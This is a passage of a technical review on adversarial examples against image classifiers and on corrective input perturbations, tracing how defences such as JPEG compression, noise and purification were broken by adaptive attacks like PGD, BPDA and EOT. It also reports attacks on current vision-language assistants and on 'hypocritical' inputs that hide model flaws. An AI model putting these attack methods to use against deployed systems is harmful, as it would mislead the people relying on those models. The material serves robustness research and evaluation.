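# Correcting adversarial predictions with benign input perturbations: methods, limits and risks

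## Adversarial inputs and the idea of correcting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard demonstration, an image classifier recognises a photograph, then mislabels it with high confidence after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013. They have since proposed many defences, but later attacks have defeated most of them. The problem remains open. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled current systems that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a roughly decade-old method that they ran on publicly available models.

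Small changes to an input can also make a model's prediction right or fairer, and a change meant to do this is called a corrective perturbation. It leaves the model's weights as they are, so an operator can use one with a classifier that would be expensive to retrain. Almost all the evidence on such corrections comes from image classification.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

An image classifier f takes an image x and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and f(x) denotes the class with the highest probability. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true label is y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Training adjusts the classifier's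 weights to reduce the loss, and an attack then changes the image to increase it without changing the weights.

In the definition of Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, an attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and x + δ is still a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most studies measure δ by the ℓ∞ norm, which registers only the largest change to any pixel. A budget of ε then means, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), that the attacker cannot alter any single pixel by more than ε. A common value is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

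The budget exists to keep the true label from changing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who could change every pixel by more than half the range could turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could withstand that. Real attackers need not respect an ℓ∞ limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this model of the attacker highly limited. They still argue for using it, because a classifier that fails within such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

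The standard way of finding δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues established as the benchmark attack. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in that direction.
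4. If a pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))], where Π is the clipping in step 4. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack of seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with original value 100 can therefore end anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient is positive at every step, the attack brightens it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then clipping holds it at 108. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

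PGD increases the model's loss step by step from a starting point, so it could in principle end at a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked versions of its training images. Adversarial training became the standard baseline for other defences. Designers of corrections often apply them to the inputs of an adversarially trained model, so part of the robustness they report comes from that model.

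### Putting a correction in front of the classifier

A correction step is a function g that changes the input before the classifier f receives it, so that the deployed system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this notation for a large family of defences in which g(x) ≈ x, meaning that the corrected image stays close to the input image. If the correction adds a perturbation c(x), then g(x) = x + c(x). The static model is the classifier without g.

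The attacker perturbs the input before the defender does, so g receives x + δ. An attack on the whole system needs a δ within the budget ε for which f(g(x + δ)) ≠ y. The defender's change has its own limit, which need not equal ε.

The difficulty of computing a correction depends mainly on whether the true label y is available. Someone who knows y can run PGD with the sign reversed to lower the loss on y. A defender at test time does not know y and has to use a substitute, such as the classifier's own first guess or a model of what ordinary images look like. Some systems compute a new perturbation for every input, which can make classification many times slower, while others fix a pattern or a rule in advance and reuse it.

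The purpose of the change depends on who applies it. A defender wants correct answers from a system under attack. The owner of a physical object may want cameras to recognise it more reliably. An attacker can use the same mathematics to produce hypocritical examples, which are inputs the model would normally get wrong, perturbed so that it gets them right and its flaw stays hidden.

| Correction | True label | When someone computes the change | Who applies it |
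|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation or random noise | Unknown | Rule set in advance | Defender |
| Step along the classifier's own gradient | Unknown | For each input | Defender |
| Purification: moving the input towards typical clean data | Unknown | For each input | Defender |
| Pattern on an object, to aid recognition | Known | In advance | Owner of the object |
| Perturbation trained for fairer decisions | Known during training only | In advance | Operator of the model |
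| Hypocritical example | Known | For each input | Attacker |

### Measuring whether a correction works

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a specified attack. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack then makes it misclassify 50 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 40%.

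A correction can lower either figure because it acts on images the classifier already got right as well as those it got wrong. If the static model has a clean accuracy of 95%, and the correction fixes half of the errors but spoils 3% of the right answers, the system gains 2.5 percentage points and loses 2.85, so its clean accuracy falls to 94.65%.

Robust accuracy means little unless the reader knows which attack was used to measure it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unattacked test images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it.

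When a model has a correction step, an oblivious attack targets only the static model f and ignores the correction step g, while an adaptive attack targets both together. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) makes the same distinction between "oblivious" and "full" adversarial examples, and found that correction steps trained on full examples held up better against adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the enemy knows how the system works.

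Measured robust accuracy can be much lower when an attack targets the complete system instead of the static model alone. Shi and colleagues reported in 2020 that their correction step gave a robust accuracy of 51.02% on CIFAR-10 against FGSM examples computed on the static model. Croce and colleagues attacked the complete system and reduced that accuracy to 3.7%. They re-tested nine defences that adapt to each input at test time, some by changing the input and some by changing the model's internal state, and in every case measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. Four of the nine defences made the classifier easier to attack.

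A defence that withstands its designer's adaptive attacks may still be vulnerable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already faced adaptive attacks by their own designers. Most of the successful attacks were simpler than the designers' failed ones. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored by hand to the specific defence.

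**Gradient masking.** The most common reason for such reversals is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, although misclassified inputs are still just as close to the original ones. Rescaling a model's scores can cause it. For example, a two-class classifier that scores the right class 2 and the wrong class 1 gives the right class a probability of 73%. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes no decisions, but the computer then rounds the probability to exactly 100%, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 model with roughly this problem. Almost all its gradient entries were zero, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to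 make PGD effective again.

An attacker can also attack a defended model without using its gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training a substitute model, computing adversarial examples on it, and sending them to the target. This method produced misclassification rates of up to 71.25% on one model whose defence covered only small perturbations.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. They also listed signs that a defence may depend on masked gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses, or attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Shi and colleagues' published results show the first sign, with the one-step attack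 FGSM often doing more damage than the iterative attack PGD.

**BPDA.** Correction steps are prone to gradient masking because many of them contain operations with no usable gradient. For example, rounding each pixel to one of eight brightness levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the true correction step g when computing the classifier's output, but replaces it with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. Since g(x) ≈ x, the simplest replacement is the identity. The attack then takes the gradient of the classifier f at the corrected image and applies it to the uncorrected one. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still succeeds.

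The identity function approximates g less well when g is a long chain of small steps. To attack the correction by Shi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the intermediate images g produces, which steered the whole chain towards a wrong answer.

Other corrections use randomness, for instance by shifting or resizing the image by an unpredictable amount. An adversarial perturbation fitted to one random draw may fail on the next, so an attacker using **expectation over transformation (EOT)** samples many draws at each step and follows the average of their gradients. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed EOT for physical objects, whose appearance varies with camera angle and lighting. They 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier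 labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two.

To make results comparable, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One model by Pang and colleagues shows why the test needs different kinds of attack. Its accuracy was 89.48% under the PGD version with cross-entropy, 35.82% under Square Attack, and zero under the other two. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the difference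 exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

AutoAttack was built for static models, and careless use on a corrected model can make the correction look more effective than it is. When AutoAttack fails to fool the static model, it returns the image unchanged, so an evaluator who passes its output to the full system is largely testing on clean images. Croce and colleagues measured this effect on a defence that modifies the classifier's last layers. The static model alone scored 53.9%. With the defence, the score was 60.9% when they transferred AutoAttack's output in this way, and 52.2% when they transferred perturbations that PGD had made as strong as it could.

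### The first corrective perturbations

Two groups reported in 2017 that small changes to the input can raise a trained network's accuracy, and each presented the finding as the first of its kind. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and Lim (2017), in *Guided Perturbations*, worked mainly on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. Their method needs no true labels. The network makes its prediction, and the method treats the most probable class at each pixel as if it were correct. It computes the corresponding gradient back to the input, adds a small step along the sign of that gradient, and runs the network a second time. (The published formula describes the gradient as that of a loss, which would make the step lower the network's confidence. The derivation in the appendix shows that the step raises the score of the predicted class.)

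Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that making a network more confident in its own predictions can correct some of them because neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping patches of the image. If most of a cow's pixels are already labelled "cow", the step strengthens the evidence for a cow across the neighbourhood, and the stray pixels change to "cow" too. The pattern of changes fits this account, since the corrected pixels lay mostly inside objects and the newly wrong ones along their edges, where the surroundings are ambiguous. A step in the opposite direction acted as an attack, and pseudo-labels drawn at random made predictions worse. Using the true labels improved the result far more than using the network's own predictions did, which gives an idea of how much a defender loses by not knowing y.

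The gains in segmentation were modest but consistent. One network's score on the test set of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard benchmark, rose from 67.2 to 69.3, with improvements in 19 of 21 classes. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. For another network, the extra passes raised the time per image from 0.12 to 0.33 seconds.

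A whole-image classifier has no neighbouring outputs to help correct its prediction, and strengthening the top-scoring class would normally leave the prediction unchanged. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore computed gradients using the labels of the three most similar training images. Accuracy rose from 98.92% to 99.15% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 76.31% to 76.95% on CIFAR-10. These are net gains of 23 and 64 images on test sets of 10,000, which is weak evidence that the idea works beyond segmentation.

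In *Butterfly Effect*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2017) trained a generator network to produce the perturbations while keeping the classifier frozen. The generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation to add to it. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict whether the classifier will get the perturbed image right, and the generator learns to produce perturbations that the discriminator predicts will succeed. Training requires true labels, but the trained generator needs only the image. The same method becomes an attack if success is defined as a wrong prediction. A penalty on the perturbation's total size, rather than a fixed budget ε, keeps it small, and a weaker penalty allowed larger gains in accuracy.

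On STL-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of a ResNet50 classifier trained from scratch rose from 61% to between 78% and 85%, depending on the generator. The accuracy of a ResNet50 pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset rose from 92.0% to 93.6%. Reversing the objective reduced the pretrained classifier's accuracy to about 5%.

The weak classifier probably gained so much because the generator did much of the recognising and passed its answer to the classifier as a faint pattern. The generator contained a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so it brought knowledge that the classifier lacked, and Yoo and colleagues themselves describe the perturbation as a summary of information from a large external dataset. An older design, VGG16, rose from 52% to 92.4% with the perturbations, while the same design with ImageNet pre-training reached only 83.4% without them. The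 1.6 points gained by the pre-trained ResNet50 are a better guide to what a correction adds when the classifier is already good. That gain is far smaller than the fall of some 87 points that the same method caused as an attack.

Both groups were correcting ordinary mistakes, on images that nobody had attacked.

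## When a small change can undo an attack

Correcting an attacked image is harder than correcting an ordinary mistake because the attacker chose the error and may have anticipated the correction. Working through a small classifier by hand shows when a small change can restore the right answer and what the defender must know to find that change.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 input values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. A truly positive example scores +0.5. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.1 per value lowers each value that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each value that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the classifier answers "negative".

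The equal and opposite change brings the score back to +0.5. It fits within the attack's budget, and the defender can compute it from the weights alone. But the same change also moves a truly negative input from −0.5 to +0.5, making a correct prediction wrong. Both inputs score −0.5 before the change, so the defender cannot use the score to decide which one to correct. Without the label, a corrector needs some other signal to detect any difference between the inputs' 100 values.

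### What random noise can undo

The simplest correction that needs no label is random noise. If the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every input, most of the changes to the score cancel out. The score typically moves by 0.1 × √(100 × 0.1²) = 0.1, a tenth of what the attacker achieves with changes of the same size. The ratio of the attacker's effect to the effect of noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, it would be about 55 if all the weights were equal in size.

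Noise therefore corrects a prediction only if the attack barely pushed the input across the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. If the score is −0.05, the noise has to raise it by half a standard deviation, which happens about 31% of the time. If the score is −0.5, the noise has to raise it by five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. Noise also has about a 31% chance of making a correct prediction wrong if its score is +0.05.

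A majority vote over many noisy copies does not help this classifier. For an attacked input that scores −0.05, about 69% of the copies score below zero, so the vote returns the wrong class. A vote can correct the error only if the boundary bends so that most directions from the attacked input lead back to the true class.

The boundaries of real networks do bend in this way around some adversarial examples. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations of up to 8/255, then added random noise of up to the same size. Against FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest perturbation, one draw of noise raised accuracy from 0.04% to 84.37%. If the boundary were flat, fewer than half of the draws could have succeeded, so FAB's examples must lie in small pockets surrounded mostly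 by the true class. Against PGD, which keeps raising the loss after crossing the boundary, accuracy stayed at zero. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.78% to 91.32%.

This noise adds no protection against an attacker who can choose the attack method. Wu and colleagues also counted an image as robust only if all nine of their attacks failed on it. On this measure, the ordinary classifier's accuracy stayed at zero with noise, and that of one adversarially trained classifier went from 53.06% to 53.02%.

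### Signals that can replace the label

A corrector can use four kinds of signal: closeness to the decision boundary, uneven sensitivity to noise, a model of clean data, and performance on a second task. Each makes an assumption about the attack that an adaptive attacker can try to violate.

A small change can undo an attack when the altered input lies close to the classifier's decision boundary. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) made nine altered versions of an image of a handwritten 0, each of which a classifier read as a different wrong digit. They then sampled 10,000 points from a small cube around each version, and the classifier labelled most of them 0. Their defence takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for such points, using the largest cube that doesn't lower accuracy on a set of clean images.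 On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a strong attack from 100% to below 7%.

The vote relies on the attacker stopping just past the boundary. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) presents an attack that must fool the classifier on 20 slightly shifted copies of the image at once, which leaves a margin around the adversarial example. On a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the vote was right for 71% of the examples that had barely crossed the boundary, but for only 5% of those with a margin. Creating the margin took little extra distortion, with the average rising from 0.82 to 1.13 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

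**Uneven sensitivity to noise.** Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, considered plain noise a poor correction and used it to test predictions instead. Their method adds noise to an image many times and records how each class's score changes relative to the predicted class's score. These changes tend to have no particular direction on a clean image, but tend to favour the true class on an attacked one. If the average change towards any class exceeds that class's threshold, the method switches its prediction to the class that exceeds its threshold by the most. Roth and colleagues reported 96% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 92% on attacked ones.

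They explicitly assume that common attacks find perturbations that "overfit to specifics of x", so noise partly undoes them. Within months, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) described how to bypass the test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts a later attack that used PGD with a custom objective. Its designers blamed the test's failure on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. The reverse of the assumption can hold in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where attacked images can be unusually stable under noise.

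An attacker who makes an adversarial image stable under noise has to push it deeper into the wrong class. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tries to exploit this with two tests. Random noise rarely changes the label of a clean image, but a few gradient steps do. An attacked image that passes the noise test needs more gradient steps to change its label, so the second test can detect it. When the attacker optimised against both tests, the method detected 49% of adversarial ImageNet images and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented this defence too.

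Purification uses a generative model trained on unattacked images to move the input towards images that are typical under that model. It assumes that the attack moved the image away from typical data and that moving it back will put it in the right class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) gave early reason to doubt the first assumption. In it, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods and concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial images from regular ones. The generative model must also cover the images that the system will receive. According to *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), a purifier can spoil an unattacked image that differs slightly from the purifier's training data, even if the classifier alone would get it right.

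Some networks also learn a second task whose answer comes from the image itself, such as recognising how far it has been rotated. The defender can measure the loss on this task without knowing the image's label, and changes the image to reduce that loss. The defender assumes that an attack on the main task also damages performance on the second, and that repairing the second also repairs the first. An adaptive attacker can look for a perturbation that damages only the main task. Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both proposed corrections that use this kind of loss. Shi and colleagues' correction failed under adaptive attack. Mao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 63.83% for theirs, but Croce and colleagues measured 58.4%, a point below the 59.4% of the static model.

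### The corrected system is itself a classifier

Whatever signal it uses, the corrected system f(g(x)) takes an image and returns a label, so it is also a classifier with its own errors. An attacker can search directly for an image near x that the whole system gets wrong, rather than defeating g first and then f. Against such an attacker, a correction adds robustness only if it leaves fewer errors within the perturbation budget or makes the remaining ones harder to find.

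The linear example shows how a correction can merely shift errors from one class to the other. If g always adds the change that raises the score by 1.0, then f(g(x)) is the original classifier with its threshold moved from 0 to −1.0. Positive inputs become harder to attack, but the system misclassifies every negative input with a score above −1.0, even without an attack.

A reliable way of detecting attacks would solve the problem, at least in principle. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone who has a robust detector can build a corrector from it. Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the image. An attacker now moves x by at most ε/2, and the detector rejects the result. The corrector works as follows:

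1. Search all images within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is within range.
2. Output the detector's label for that image. The image lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the label is right.

The change that turns the attacked image into the accepted one is a corrective perturbation. The argument follows the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

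The search in step 1 is intractable for a neural network, so Tramèr used the proof to check whether other researchers' claims were plausible. The published results for 12 of 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One implied a robust accuracy of 75% at a budget where the best existing classifier reached 30%. But passing the check proves little, because the detector by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, and attackers defeated it.

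A corrector may have one advantage over a fixed classifier because it can compute after receiving the attack. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) note in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a defender could in principle publish this computation as part of the model, if it fits within the model's size limit. But under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input beats every fixed model within that limit.

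In this task, each question is a stage in a long calculation, and a valid answer is a sufficiently later stage. An attacker can feed a fixed model's answers back to it as new questions, in encrypted form, until they pass the stages computed in training and the model fails. A defender who computes after seeing the question can continue the calculation from that stage. The result proves that computation at test time can add robustness in a task designed for the proof, where each question has many valid answers. It does not prove this for image classification.

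### What makes the attacker's search harder

A larger margin between an input and the decision boundary makes attacks harder. In the linear example, changing each input value by only 0.05 can move the clean input to the boundary. If training raised its score to +1.5 without enlarging the weights, an attack with a budget of 0.1 would leave the score at +0.5, which is still correct. Tripling all the weights would also raise the score to +1.5, but it would triple the attacker's shift too, so the attack would still succeed. Adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary. Wu and colleagues' main method depends on a related effect of this training, which makes the true class's score less sensitive to small changes than the scores of wrong classes.

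Randomness also hinders an attacker who cannot predict the draw, because the perturbation then has to work for most draws. To succeed about 98% of the time in the linear example with noise, the attacker must push the score to −0.2 instead of just below zero. That raises the necessary change from 0.05 to 0.07 per input, which is still within a budget of 0.1. Gluch and colleagues cite game-theoretic studies in which randomised classifiers help against attacks. Tramèr leaves open whether randomness at test time can make models more robust in practice, and suspects that a proof like his own might rule it out.

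Other features of a correction make errors harder to find without removing them. A long chain of steps in g weakens BPDA and, as Croce and colleagues point out, can also make gradients vanish or explode. Slow inference has a similar effect. The nine defences they tested took between 2 and 518 times as long as the static model to classify an image, so a thorough attack on the slowest ones requires a lot of computation. A better attack or more computation can still find the errors in both cases.

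Keeping the correction secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks computed on one suitable purifier transferred to the other purifiers tested, so an attacker can succeed without access to the exact correction step. Some recent evaluations account for all this. *TARO* (2026) introduces a diffusion-based purifier and evaluates it by attacking the purifier and classifier together, averaging over the randomness, and preserving the gradient through the purifier's inner loop.

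### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether the closeness of adversarial examples is surprising at all, given how often classifiers fail on noisy images. For a linear classifier the two are linked exactly. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around an image causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance

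d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the ordinary Euclidean distance. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. The classifier can thus get 99% of such copies right and still have an error more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues tested how well this formula fits neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of its noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training increased both the noise level the networks tolerated and the distance to the nearest error.

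They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. If the error rate on noisy copies of an image is μ < 1/2, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The bound still applies after adding a deterministic correction step, because f(g(x)) is also a classifier. If the corrected system gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, then at least half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error.

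Accuracy under noise is also much easier to measure than robust accuracy, and measuring it can expose gradient masking. Ford and colleagues re-tested several defences that attackers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. However, the two measures do not always improve together. An adversarially trained MNIST classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary one but was no more accurate under noise.

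The success of noise against FAB shows that a flat boundary poorly describes the immediate surroundings of the smallest adversarial examples, even where it accurately predicts their distance from the clean image. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) found that thin decision boundaries are associated with overfitting and lower robustness to both attacks and ordinary corruptions.

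## Fixed transformations and random noise

The simplest correction steps follow a rule the defender chose in advance, such as compressing the image, rounding its colours, blurring it, resizing it or adding noise. They need no gradients or search, so most take little compute. They also restore the right answer for many attacked images, as long as the attacker didn't account for them.

### What each transformation removes

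JPEG compression divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. A perturbation disappears if it is too small to push any pattern's strength past a rounding threshold. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats help mainly by suppressing fine detail.

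In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM and then compressed them at JPEG quality 75 out of 100. On clean images, the network gave its top class an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 reduced this average to below 0.15, and compression raised it back to just over 0.4. For perturbations of 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference.

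They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well. They took the changes that JPEG compression would have made to an attacked image, shuffled them across the pixels, and added them to the image. The original class became even less probable than before. The benefit of JPEG therefore depends on where its changes fall, which fits the earlier calculation that random changes mostly cancel out.

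Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduced MNIST digits to pure black and white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 then still rounds to the same colour if an attacker shifts it by 0.3. Against one strong attack, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.43% to 99.33%.

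Rounding suits MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. In a photograph, pixel values can fall anywhere in the range, including near a rounding threshold, where rounding can enlarge a small change instead of removing it. With 3 bits per colour, the eight levels are about 36 apart on a scale from 0 to 255. If the pixel values are evenly spread, a perturbation of 8 leaves 78% of them at the same level and moves the other 22% by about 36. The average shift is still 8, so rounding would barely weaken the attack on the linear classifier described earlier. On CIFAR-10, with rounding to 4 bits, the classifier correctly labelled 84% of the images from an attack that minimises the total perturbation, but only 21% of those from FGSM.

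A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases isolated extreme values. It therefore works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. It raised accuracy on one such attack from 0% to 88%, whereas rounding to 4 bits achieved 7%. Non-local smoothing replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area, which preserves edges better. Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with an attacker who ignored the correction, and measured clean accuracy separately:

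| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under the eleven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| Non-local smoothing | 91.18% | 53.00% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 pixels | 89.29% | 77.27% |

The transformations that corrected more attacked images also caused more errors on clean ones. Based on these figures, the median filter lowers overall accuracy unless attackers have altered at least 7% of the inputs.

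Xu and colleagues advised against using any of these transformations alone, because an attacker can exploit the rounding. If every pixel of an image is either 0.49 or 0.51, a person sees uniform grey, but rounding to black and white can turn it into any picture the attacker chooses. They instead proposed a detector that compares the classifier's predictions before and after the transformation and flags the input if they differ too much.

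### Random resizing, cropping and reconstruction

A random transformation prevents the attacker from knowing exactly which image the classifier will receive. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 background. This allows 12,528 arrangements of each image. The network needed no retraining and still correctly classified 97.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

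When attackers ignored the random resizing, its benefit depended strongly on the attack. It raised the static model's accuracy from zero to 98.3% and 96.9% against two iterative attacks, but only from 33.0% to 52.4% against FGSM with a budget of 10/255. Xie and colleagues suggested that the difference arose because iterative attacks fit their perturbations too closely to one network and one alignment of the pixels. Their method, combined with an adversarially trained model, came second among 107 teams in a defence competition at the NIPS 2017 conference.

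Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five corrections on ImageNet. Three were JPEG compression, rounding to 3 bits, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two rebuilt the image:

- **Total variation minimisation** keeps a random selection of pixels and computes the smoothest image consistent with them.
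- **Image quilting** replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches of clean images, so that none of the attacker's pixels remain.

When the attacker was unaware of the correction, averaging over crops gave the right answer for 40–60% of attacked images, and the two reconstruction methods did so for 30–40%. Without any correction, the network's accuracy on clean images was 76%. Quilting severely reduced this accuracy, but retraining the network on quilted images restored it to about 70%. With retraining, clean accuracy was about 66% for total variation minimisation and 65% for cropping. Retraining also improved the results on attacked images, but the classifier then no longer has the advantage of being left unchanged.

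Both groups expected randomness to hinder attackers who knew about the correction. Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and have no usable gradient. Xie and colleagues thought an attack covering all 12,528 arrangements was "computationally impossible", and tested attackers who prepared for a small fixed set.

### The 2018 reversal

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked both defences and a third called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the digits record whether the brightness exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, this encoding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

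Athalye and colleagues attacked cropping and random resizing with EOT. They attacked JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction with BPDA, using the identity as the replacement function. Total variation minimisation and image quilting are random and lack a usable gradient, so they attacked both by combining EOT and BPDA. For thermometer encoding, they used BPDA with a gradual ramp in place of each abrupt change from 0 to 1.

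| Defence | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the five transformations tested by Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

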